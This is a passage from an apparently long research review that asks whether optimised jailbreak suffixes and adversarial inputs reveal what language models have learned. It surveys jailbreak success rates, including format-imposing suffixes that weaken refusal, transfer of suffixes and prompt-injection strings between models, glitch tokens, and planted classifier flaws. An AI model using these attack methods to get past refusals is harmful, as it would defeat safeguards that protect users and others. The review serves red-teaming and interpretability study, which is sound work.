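A suffix could still convey something that applies to any topic, such as how to answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing the Unseen* that some do. They use "feature" to mean a recognisable property of a model's answers, such as being in verse, rather than a property of the input. They optimised suffixes to make chatbots answer harmless questions either as poetry or point by point, then added the same suffixes to 520 harmful requests.

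| Model and format | Harmless questions answered in the format | Harmful requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, structured | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama2-7B, poetry | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, structured | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-7B, poetry | 74.2% | 66.8% |

The search didn't target harm or refusal, yet three of the four suffixes weakened refusal. The fourth didn't, which shows that imposing a format isn't enough to weaken refusal. Each row describes a single suffix, so the contrast may be partly due to chance, but it reappeared when Zhao and colleagues optimised free vectors instead of tokens. On Llama2-7B, the vectors for the structured format succeeded on 99.4% of harmful requests and those for poetry on 3.8%. On Llama3-8B, the figures were 93.6% and 5.4%.

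One possible reason is that a point-by-point answer has a predictable opening, such as "1.", which replaces the usual first words of a refusal, whereas a poem can open in many ways. If so, the structured suffix might exploit shallow safety alignment in the same way as a suffix optimised for "Sure".

Zhao and colleagues also optimised suffixes on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then checked for side effects on harmless questions. One suffix made of tokens succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama2-7B and also produced bullet points in 78.4% of answers to harmless questions. One free vector made answers resemble BASIC programs, and another made them repetitive. Each of these two styles appeared in between 54% and 63% of answers to harmless questions.

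The search's goal may explain some of this, because the targets were whole harmful answers. If many of them were lists, the loss would have favoured suffixes that produced lists. This explanation is less likely for BASIC. However, Zhao and colleagues identified the styles by reading answers, and they acknowledge that they could not recognise a style for some suffixes. Style also did not predict success well. One set of vectors succeeded on 93.5% of harmful requests but produced its storytelling style in only about a quarter of harmless answers.

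The bullet-point suffix passes part of the test for a claim about meaning, because it affects harmless questions as an instruction to use bullet points would. It would pass the rest only if the plain English instruction weakened refusal about as much as the suffix does. Otherwise, the bullet points would be a by-product of whatever stops the refusal.

To measure a suffix's influence, Zhao and colleagues compared the last layer's activation for the request and suffix together with the activations for the request alone and for the suffix alone. They used the Pearson correlation:

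corr(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X · σ_Y)

X and Y are two activations, cov is their covariance across the individual values, and each σ is a standard deviation. The result is 1 if a rise in one activation's values always comes with an exactly proportional rise in the other's, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
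| Row of exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Poetry (vectors) | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| GCG, optimised for one request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Structured format (vectors) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Repetition (vectors) | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| BASIC (vectors) | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The suffixes that overturn refusals have higher correlations in the last column. But a correlation measures resemblance, not influence, and the two columns aren't shares of a total. If the request and the suffix separately produced the same activation, the two correlations would be equal, whichever text was responsible. One large value can also dominate a correlation. The activations (1, −1, 0, 50) and (−1, 1, 0, 50) have a correlation of 0.998, although their first two values have opposite signs.

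As with refusal directions, a measurement from the last layer may mostly reflect a change in the answer's first word. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples suggests that the request does affect the final answer, although they infer from the low correlations that it has little effect. When they asked for three tips for staying healthy and added the BASIC suffix, the model wrote health tips in the style of a BASIC program. The request determined the topic, even though the correlation for this suffix was only 0.17.

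### Transfer between models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffixes on 13 open chatbots of the time and found much less transfer than many people expected from Zou and colleagues' results. Many had believed that a single suffix could break almost any chatbot. Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on the same groups of models that Zou and colleagues had used. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on average they produced no additional harmful answers from Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B. Those three had learned from preferences between answers, whereas MPT and Guanaco had learned only from example dialogues.

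Nakkiran's attacks on image classifiers had already shown that an attack can succeed on one model without exploiting anything that other models share. But some of the failures Meade and colleagues observed may only be due to a poor search. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. If a suffix barely works on the model it was optimised on, its failure on other models reveals little about what the models have in common.

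Suffixes could work on many requests without working on many models. On four chatbots trained to refuse by fine-tuning on examples, suffixes optimised for 25 requests worked better on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the original 25. They also worked on requests from other collections, including requests for hate speech.

Meade and colleagues made one of the four models by fine-tuning the base version of Llama-2-7B on dialogues that included the official Llama-2 chatbot's answers. It refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the official chatbot (0.2% harmful answers, compared with 0%), but GCG broke it much more easily. Both models had the same pretraining, so the difference must have come from how they learned to refuse. A suffix might therefore transfer because two models have similarly weak safety training, even if they have little else in common.

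In more recent models, transfer still seems to occur mostly within families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) examines a related attack, in which text hidden in material an AI agent reads makes the agent carry out an attacker's task. Suffixes optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These commercial models may have extra defences against such strings, so the low rates don't prove that they lack the underlying weakness.

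Transfer can also be lopsided. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. A suffix strong enough to overcome Llama's refusals may be stronger than Qwen requires.

### Do shared attacks mean shared representations?

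In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, attacks transferred when the training data led the networks to arrange their features alike. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) propose a similar explanation for chatbots in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They compared 380 pairs drawn from 20 open models, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts, most of which were not optimised strings. They measured two models' similarity by how often the same harmless prompts, from a set of 10,000, were close together in both models' activation spaces. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other in highly similar pairs, but only sometimes in less similar pairs.

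Angell and colleagues also found that training one model on another's harmless answers made the models' representations more similar and increased the transfer of attacks between them. However, this training changes a model's outputs as well as its representations, and similar outputs may be enough for attacks to transfer.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proved this for a simple case. Suppose one network turns an input x into the activation φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). A second network stores Q⁻¹φ(x) instead, where Q is any invertible matrix, and reads it with the weights Qᵀw. Then

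(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

for every input. The two networks always give the same output, so any change to the input that fools one also fools the other, even though their activations differ. A vector added directly to the activations will usually have different effects on the two networks. Gupta and colleagues saw the same contrast in chatbots. Jailbreaks made of free vectors worked on the model they were optimised for but mostly failed on others, whereas text suffixes could transfer.

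The proof shows that transfer doesn't require matching activations. It doesn't rule out shared representations in a looser sense, because two networks related by Q could still represent the same features along different directions. Real models also don't compute identical functions. Training makes them agree on ordinary text, but we would still need to explain why they respond alike to a string that is nothing like it.

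Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within families of models, GCG strings transferred more between models with more similar activations, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, although we would expect a positive correlation if similar representations were the general cause of transfer. Within a family, overlapping training data could produce both the similarity and the transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues cite *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) as evidence that such overlap has both effects.

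Wertheizer and colleagues also tried to test causally whether suffixes transfer because models share representations. They trained Mistral-7B to represent harmful requests differently from another model, and the success of transferred suffixes fell from 36% to about 1%. But the training had other objectives, including one that moved activations towards the refusal direction. When they removed the objective of making the representations differ and kept the rest, transfer still fell to zero, although the model also refused many more harmless requests. The original drop is therefore not good evidence that the suffixes depended on shared representations.

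### Training the same model again

A learned weakness should reappear if developers train a new model on the same data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts, many of them written by people, rather than with newly optimised suffixes. They pretrained three separate models on each of 25 datasets. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 chatbots. For each pair of chatbots, they correlated how often each prompt got past refusal.

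The average correlation was 0.984 for chatbots from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data. Repeating one run with the same starting values and data order gave only 0.844, because small differences in the computer's arithmetic changed the course of training.

A correlation of 0.811 means much of the pattern reappears, partly because some jailbreaks are strong and some requests are easy to refuse. On a subset of prompts where Chang and colleagues could remove both effects, the gap between chatbots from the same run and chatbots from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Which combinations of jailbreak and request succeeded therefore depended heavily on the individual run. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both chatbots in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs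 on the same data.

Neither the learned-structure claim nor its rival fits these results perfectly. The part of the pattern that reappears could reflect structure that any similar model would learn, or a flaw in the architecture and safety training that all 150 chatbots shared. This part doesn't seem to depend much on the pretraining data, since changing the data lowered the correlation by only 0.032. The part that disappears arose by chance in one run, even when the jailbreak involved works on many requests.

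The chatbots had at most a billion parameters, and larger models might vary less. But a search fits a suffix to one model, so optimised suffixes might depend on accidents of training even more than these prompts did. Repeating the experiment with GCG suffixes would show how well they still work after the model is retrained.

Until then, transfer supports the learned-structure claim only to the extent that the models are independent of each other. Success on one model from another developer, with different data and safety training, is better evidence than success on ten fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Such success seems rare in recent models, at least for suffixes optimised on a single small model.

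## When has searching for inputs revealed something that could be checked?

A string's success on many requests or models is only indirect evidence of what a model has learned. A few searches have been more useful because they led to claims about a model or its training data that researchers could test without repeating the search.

### Trigger words and quirks in the training data

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences, which they called universal triggers, that make a model give a chosen answer whatever the input. The search minimises an average over a dataset:

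E[ L(ỹ, f(trigger, t)) ]

Here t is an input from the dataset, f is the model, ỹ is the answer the attacker wants, and L is the loss for that answer. Because the loss is averaged over inputs, a trigger can't depend on the peculiarities of one input.

One of their tasks was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The models were trained on SNLI, a dataset in which crowd workers wrote the second sentences. They searched for a single word to put in front of the second sentence. When they added "nobody", one model's accuracy on pairs where the second sentence did follow fell from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a model not used in the search fell from 90.9% to 0.5%.

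Earlier researchers had already found, without attacking any model, that some words in the second sentence predict the label. Crowd workers may have taken shortcuts, such as adding a negation whenever they needed a contradiction. A standard measure of such associations is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences and a third of all pairs are contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, about 0.33% of pairs would be contradictions containing it. If the actual figure is 0.9%, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. "Nobody" ranked highest on this measure, and the other triggers also scored highly for the labels they produced.

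Wallace and colleagues then chose words from the counts alone. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to between 1.5% and 3.8%. This is stronger evidence than the match between triggers and counts, because no search had selected these words for their effect on the model. If the triggers had exploited an accident of the model's weights, word counts should not have produced equally good ones. In this case, the triggers did reveal structure the model had learned, which was the pattern in the word counts.

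The explanation has limits even for this dataset. The search largely failed to make models answer that the second sentence followed from the first. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models give this answer when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair.

Word counts explained much less in a second task, in which models answered questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. Each trigger contained a planted answer, such as "new york", surrounded by other tokens. The trigger for "why" questions included "because", the word most strongly associated with the text just before real answers to such questions. But when the researchers built triggers from strongly associated words, the best of twenty did only slightly better than the planted answer alone.

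In a more informative test, the researchers cut each question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?" The triggers then succeeded at least 96% of the time, compared with 32% to 48% for full questions. This suggests that the models select a phrase of the right type, such as a date for a "when" question. Any date is a reasonable answer to "When?", so some increase was likely, but the models selected the planted date over other dates in the passage almost every time.

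The trigger most like a jailbreak suffix remained unexplained. Wallace and colleagues found six tokens that made the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, write explicitly racist text in 63% of samples. One of the tokens named a racial group, but that word alone produced such text only 2% of the time, and the trigger still worked when another group's name replaced it. They called the trigger nonsensical and did not trace it to anything in the training data. The method that worked for SNLI would be hard to apply here because it counts how often words appear with each label, and ordinary web text has no labels.

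### Tokens that a model had hardly seen

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across a different kind of flaw while developing a search for prompts that produce a chosen word, although the search itself did not find it. Their method relied on the fact that tokens with related meanings have similar vectors, so they clustered GPT's token vectors and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few odd tokens kept appearing, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them were close to the average of all 50,257 token vectors.

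When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to other odd tokens with evasions, insults and unrelated words. They tested whether GPT-3 could repeat each token in the vocabulary, then gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 had trouble repeating. This left 374 tokens, of which they judged about 133 "truly weird". The others were mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

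They suggested a partial explanation. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from one collection of text, but the model may train on another. A username that was common in the first collection can become a token and then rarely appear in the second, so the model never learns what to do with it.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to check whether a token is under-trained. In many models, a token's input vector changes during training mainly when the token appears in the text. If the token never appears, its vector stays near its starting value, which is usually small, or weight decay shrinks it towards zero. A short vector is therefore a sign of an under-trained token. For OLMo, an open model, they could compare vector length with how often each token had occurred in training, and the two were strongly correlated for both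 common and rare tokens.

They also tested behaviour, using repetitive prompts that should make a model very likely to produce a given token. In OLMo, 191 of 49,575 tokens never reached a probability of 1%. When they tested only the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious vectors, they still found 175 of these. So they could use the vectors to narrow the search to a small group containing most of the failures before running any prompts.

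Comparing models helps separate the effect of the token from the effect of training. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 use the same tokenizer, but "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 and not in the two versions of GPT-2 that Land and Bartolo tested, so the string itself can't be the cause. GPT-J and Phi-2 also had more failing tokens overall, probably because their training text was less like the text used to build the tokenizer. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same collection of text, had only 10 failing tokens. For StarCoder2, a family of coding models, the tokenizer's text was public, and the researchers traced several strange tokens to a single document that repeated placeholder Latin to demonstrate long variable names in Java.

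This evidence doesn't fully explain what happened in ChatGPT. Land and Bartolo could not inspect its vectors, but they found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. Under-training explains why a model fails to repeat a token, but not why it outputs "distribute" instead.

Like the odd token in the invented chatbot, these real tokens have effects that come from a lack of training, not from anything the model learned about them. Several of the under-trained tokens in Llama 2 had already appeared in research on steering models' outputs. A strange token in an optimised string may therefore reflect how developers built the tokenizer more than any concept in the model.

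### Did DALL-E 2 have a hidden vocabulary?

The image generator DALL-E 2 was bad at drawing text, and when a prompt called for subtitles, the picture usually contained gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) used some of this gibberish as new prompts. A picture of two farmers talking about vegetables contained "Vicootes", which produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced pictures of birds. They concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden vocabulary in which these strings had meanings.

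This claim is about meaning, so Daras and Dimakis were right to test whether the strings kept their meanings in new contexts. They asked for the "birds" string in several artistic styles and combined it with another string that seemed to mean bugs. Some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. But the "birds" string sometimes produced flying insects, and the "bugs" string produced bugs only about half the time and mostly other animals the rest of the time. They acknowledged that many strings gave random images and that reliable ones were hard to find.

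The researchers also interpreted the strings loosely. The farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, and when one string produced pictures of birds, the researchers suggested that the birds were interfering with the crop. They could have fitted a tractor or a rain cloud into the scene just as easily. A stricter test would ask people who had not already seen the original captions to match those captions to the new pictures.

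*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) proposed a simpler explanation. The text encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" appears to share its opening fragments with *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the scientific names of two bird families. If those fragments occurred in captions of bird pictures, the model could have associated them with birds without a vocabulary of its own.

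Millière tested the general idea by constructing new words, but did not test it on the original string. "Uccoisegeljaros", made from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced images of birds in DALL-E 2. Similar hybrids produced butterflies, rabbits and lizards. Words with no meaningful parts could also work if they looked like a familiar type of name. Invented Latin species names produced organisms, and "Woldenbüchel" produced what looked like a German or Austrian village.

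These are predictions, since Millière chose what each word should produce before trying it. The results were less consistent in DALL-E mini, a separate and smaller model with a different tokenizer. One butterfly hybrid produced mushrooms there, and a bird hybrid produced houses. Millière suggests that the bird hybrid may have looked French and so produced French-looking buildings. That is possible, but almost any result can be explained after the fact if the explanation can be based on either a word's fragments or its overall look.

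The original dispute would be easy to test on a model that still responds to the string. If the fragments are responsible, the model should still generate birds when the rest of the string changes, but not when the opening fragments change. The two accounts may also be closer than they sound. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the encoder gives the string a vector close to the one for "bird", and shared fragments could explain why. The string would then carry some content for the model, but that content would come from real words, much as it did with "stars" in the evil twin of the star formation prompt.

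### Searching for an input that excites a neuron

All the searches above targeted an output. Feature visualisation instead targets something inside the network, and looks for

x* = the input x that makes a_j(x) largest

where a_j is the activation of a chosen neuron or the reading along a chosen direction. For images, the search usually starts from noise and adjusts the pixels by following the gradient. The same method can target the score for a class. Rumbelow and Watkins give the example of a classifier's "goldfish" score, for which the search produces scales and fins. If it had produced only water, we might suspect that the classifier had learned to recognise fish tanks.

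In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) adapted GCG to do this with text. Their method looks for fluent prompts that strongly activate a neuron, an output or an arbitrary direction. Fluency and activation conflict, so it returns a range of compromises called a Pareto frontier. Suppose the search finds gibberish with an activation of 10, an awkward phrase with 7 and a natural sentence with 4. It keeps all three, because none is beaten on both fluency and activation. It would discard another equally awkward phrase with an activation of 5. Thompson and colleagues also compared the results with the dataset passages that most activated the same feature, so readers can check the prompts against those passages.

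A search that targets a particular internal value is easier to interpret than a jailbreak in one respect, because we know which value it changed. *ADAPT* (2026), which presents a more recent method for the same task, notes that a jailbreak can work through several mechanisms, such as suppressing a refusal direction or hijacking attention.

Searching for inputs can still mislead us about what the value normally represents. *ADAPT* warns that a search without a fluency requirement may find prompts that activate a feature strongly but are unrelated to its usual pattern. Its rating scale gives a prompt a 5 only if the pattern is obvious and matches the examples for that feature. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) similarly objects that the pictures produced by feature visualisation can be unrelated to how a unit handles ordinary photographs.

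For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the larger of two numbers, one that measures how dog-like an image is and another that responds to a striped texture found in no photograph. Dogs raise the activation to 10 at most, but the texture can raise it to 50, so feature visualisation will find the texture. We might then conclude that the neuron detects stripes, even though on every photograph it detects dogs. Requiring prompts to be fluent reduces this risk for text by keeping the search closer to ordinary inputs, though a fluent prompt can also be unusual.

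### From a strange patch to a traffic light

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a classifier give the wrong answer when placed in a photograph. Most such patches look like coloured noise. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched over the internal activations of an image generator instead of over pixels, and this produced patches that people could describe. They scored each patch on many photographs, in random positions and with random distortions, so that it could not rely on the details of one picture.

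One patch that made a classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the classifier would label a bee as a fly whenever coloured balls appeared next to it, but the classifier might have been responding to a subtler pattern in the patch. To find out, the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier's output changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

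The traffic light is good evidence because no search had adjusted its pixels, so it contained no hidden pattern left over from the attack. The human description of the patch was enough to produce a new failure. That description had to include the bee, because the search found different-looking patches when it started from pictures of traffic lights.

However, the experiment doesn't show how often such descriptions are right. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural objects, and they showed the six photographs out of 50 in which the object had the largest effect. Bees and flies also look alike, so anything that partly hides a bee might favour "fly". Pasting in randomly chosen objects would help to measure the effect of partly hiding the bee. Casper and colleagues describe their test as a proof of concept.

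### Can people find a flaw that researchers have planted?

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in an image classifier to measure how often such methods succeed. They relabelled a small share of its training images so that, for example, it learned to classify a picture with a smiley emoji as a bullfrog and a picture with a fork as a cicada. They therefore knew the correct explanation of each flaw in advance.

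Nine search methods generated images that the classifier would assign to the wrong class in question. For each method, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. The best methods included feature-level patches, a method that replaces such patches with similar natural images, and one kind of feature visualisation that targeted the score for the wrong class. People did slightly better when shown the results of every method than when shown only those of the best one, but the difference could have been chance. No method worked for flaws triggered by the style of a whole picture, such as a jaguar-skin texture.

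Visualising neurons inside the network helped less than visualising the output for the wrong class, even though the researchers chose neurons that strongly affected that output. Casper and colleagues think this is because several neurons recognise a trigger together, while each also responds to unrelated things. This is a practical example of the problem with the invented neuron, since a picture can accurately show what excites one part of a network and still be a poor guide to why the network makes a mistake.

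Real flaws would probably be harder to find. Planted flaws tend to be unusually strong, and the people in this study chose from eight options that included the right answer. Someone examining an unexplained jailbreak suffix has no list of possible answers to choose from.

### Are attacks on hardened models easier to read?

If inputs found by searching are unreadable because models depend on fragile patterns, they should become more readable when training discourages that dependence. This happens to some degree with images. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found that feature visualisation produced much more recognisable pictures in adversarially trained classifiers. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) found similar textures in classifiers trained by two other methods that also increase robustness, whatever image the search started from. Visualisations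 of an ordinarily trained classifier showed nothing comparable. These comparisons were visual, though, and a recognisable texture may not correctly show what a neuron does.

There is less evidence for language models. Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025), in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, trained very small models on children's stories with an extra objective:

loss = error in predicting the next token + 2 × error in recovering the prompt

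The model has to recover tokens of its own prompt from the gradients of the first error. This is meant to make those gradients, which GCG also follows, point towards sensible text.

GCG succeeded 95.9% of the time against a model with ordinary training, and between 82.8% and 89.3% of the time against five of the six hardened versions. The strings were still meaningless to a reader. The researchers also measured the strings' perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. By this measure, strings for the hardened models were closer to ordinary text than strings for the ordinary model, but still very far from it. Natural prompts scored about 44, strings for the ordinary model about 17,300, and strings for the hardened models between about 8,300 and 12,300.

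This is weak evidence that robust language models would also have unreadable attacks, because most of these models were only slightly more robust. GCG succeeded just 0.8% of the time against the sixth version, and a second training run gave the same result. The sixth version could really be robust, or the training could have made the gradients less useful to GCG without removing the weakness. A search that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish the two. Gabrielli and colleagues say that this result needs further investigation.

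Better gradients may also help less with text than with images. A search over pixels follows the gradient directly, but GCG only uses the gradient to shortlist tokens and doesn't reward readability, so it might find unreadable attacks even on a model with no fragile features.

### What do the successful cases have in common?

In the successful cases, researchers turned what they had found into a claim that did not mention the original input. "Nobody" led to a claim about word counts in SNLI, "SolidGoldMagikarp" to a claim about how often tokens occur in training, and the patch with circles to a claim about bees and coloured balls. Each claim predicted the effect of inputs that no search had produced, such as "tv" or a photograph of a traffic light. Millière's hybrid words similarly tested the fragment account of DALL-E 2 on new inputs, although the original string remained untested.

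The search often contributed less to these findings than it appears to have in hindsight. Researchers already knew about the quirks in SNLI when the triggers confirmed them, and they found the odd tokens by looking at vectors. Only the search for feature-level patches led directly to a new flaw, and that result has the weakest statistical support.

The narrow targets also helped. "Contradiction" is a label with thousands of examples, so researchers knew where to look for the cause of a trigger. The GPT-2 trigger had a much vaguer target, and its tokens did not suggest any description that researchers could use to write a second trigger by hand. The same is true of most jailbreak suffixes.

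## What can go wrong in inferring a representation from a found string?

A working suffix is evidence about a model's behaviour. To infer what the model represents, researchers have to interpret the string, read the model's activations or intervene on them, and each of these can go wrong. Most of the errors have a remedy, although some remedies have weaknesses of their own.

### Working strings are plentiful

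With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, strings of 20 tokens. Suppose a model's outputs were uniformly random, so that every five-token opening was equally likely after any string. There are 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, such openings. The number of strings that would produce any given one by chance is therefore

32,000^20 / 32,000^5 = 32,000^15 ≈ 4 × 10^67

An enormous number of strings would make even a model that had learned nothing begin its response with "Sure, here is a", so the mere existence of a jailbreak string is almost no evidence about what a model has learned.

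This calculation leaves out how hard the strings would be to find. In the random model, a search that tried a million strings would have about one chance in 3 × 10^16 of success, and gradients would not help, because similar strings would have unrelated outputs. GCG often succeeds on real models after trying a tiny fraction of the possible strings, which is evidence that real models have structure that the random model lacks.

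That structure may be modest, though. A chatbot gives an affirmative opening a far higher probability than a random model would, because such openings are common in its training dialogues. The gradients of its loss are also informative enough to guide a search. Both can be true even if the string doesn't correspond to any concept.

Researchers could compare searches for harmful and harmless openings that have the same length and start out equally probable. If both kinds are equally hard to reach, a successful search reveals little about refusal in particular.

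### The search finds whatever its loss rewards

GCG's loss is low when the model is likely to begin with an affirmative reply, so any internal change that produces this opening can satisfy it. If activations move towards compliance, this may only reflect the goal of the search. The choice of loss can also determine what kind of weakness an attack exploits. Nakkiran showed this by changing the loss to find adversarial images that fooled only one classifier. Researchers can test whether their findings depend on the loss by changing it and checking which findings remain.

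The same problem arises when researchers search for directions instead of strings. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradients to find a direction such that copying an activation's component along it from one prompt to another changes the model's answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares copying along such directions with copying the whole activation, which involves no training. In the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along one learned direction just before the output changed the model's verdict on a film review three times as much as copying the whole activation did.

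Copying part of an activation from one prompt to another can change a model's output more than copying all of it. Suppose the activations for two prompts differ by (3, −2), and the model scores an answer by adding the two numbers. Copying the whole activation changes the score by 3 − 2 = 1, but copying only the first number changes it by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, and a search that always rewards a larger effect will pick out such parts.

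They then changed only the objective, making its target the effect of replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, the effect of the learned directions just before the output fell from far above this target to close to it. This shows that the size of a learned effect depends on the objective as well as on the network. It doesn't show that the new directions are more faithful to the model, because the new objective rewarded matching the target.

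This is a reason to be cautious about the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient search. They chose those directions for their effect, so we would expect the effect to be large. The difference-of-means direction is less exposed to this problem because it comes from a subtraction, although Arditi and colleagues chose its layer and position by how well it controlled refusal.

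Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. If the learned effect is larger, the excess isn't further evidence about the model. If copying the whole activation has no effect, the learned effect isn't evidence that the model uses that place. At one word of a second test sentence, a learned direction had about half the effect of replacing the whole input, while copying the whole activation had almost none.

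### Many different strings do the same job

A search returns one string, but a search from another starting point would usually return a different one. Melamed and colleagues stopped each search as soon as the string imitated the original prompt well enough, so they kept the first adequate string they reached. The string that imitated their sentence about Tom playing in the grass contained "Bananas", "goat" and "Jazz". Each of these tokens had less than a twentieth of the full stop's influence, so a reader who found meaning in "goat" would be interpreting a token that hardly affected the output.

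Repeating the search from different starting points shows which details of a string are arbitrary. Two suffixes may share no tokens but still lower the same measurement inside the model. An explanation should then account for that drop, but may not need to account for the specific tokens.

A feature that recurs across found strings can still be a product of the search method. For example, rare tokens are common in jailbreak suffixes, but they are also common in strings that imitate harmless prompts, so they probably have little to do with refusal. Running the same search with an unrelated goal helps identify features that come from the method.

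### A probe can detect an attack without explaining it

A probe may separate attacks from ordinary text by a difference that the model never uses. The probes for optimised prompts relied on values that, in most layers, mattered about as much for natural prompts. Kirch and colleagues' probes may have detected only familiar attacks.

Tanyel and Ayvaz cite an example from outside jailbreaking. A probe could read the moral framing of a question from a model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Their theory predicts that researchers could still find a direction in such a model that changed the verdict. Intervening along a trained direction could therefore seem to confirm the probe's finding even when the framing doesn't affect the verdict.

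One remedy is a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If accuracy is almost as high on those labels, the original probe's accuracy on the real ones may come from its flexibility. Even a probe that passes this test needs supporting evidence from an intervention, preferably one that restores values the model computed itself.

### A reading can change its meaning on unusual text

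Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described a related mistake in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Each collection on its own would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

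In one test, two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. When a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron, both annotators found a pattern 80% of the time. The figure was 82% for sentences that scored highest along a random direction, and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. A pattern in a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is special, since random directions produce patterns about as often.

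Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to come from one cluster and have something in common. The four sentence collections they used occupied different regions of activation space, so the cluster at the far end changed with the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which vary along a direction throughout the space, from dataset-level concepts, which vary along a direction only in the region that one collection occupies.

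A refusal direction could also be a dataset-level concept. Researchers usually compute it from ordinary requests, but a request with a jailbreak suffix is off-distribution. Suppose that on ordinary text, a reading of 5 along the direction goes with refusal and 0 with compliance, but any string of stray punctuation lowers the reading by 3. A suffix that lowers it from 5 to 2 might then seem to suppress refusal when the drop comes only from the added punctuation.

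Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections of text. For suffixes, these should include random strings and failed attacks, and the reading should still predict whether the model refuses. Ball and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring on this point, because attacks that lowered the reading more also succeeded more often in all four chatbots they tested.

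A normal detector reading can also mislead, because attackers can optimise inputs to suppress the signals the detector uses, as Hu and colleagues note.

### Interventions can create the effect they measure

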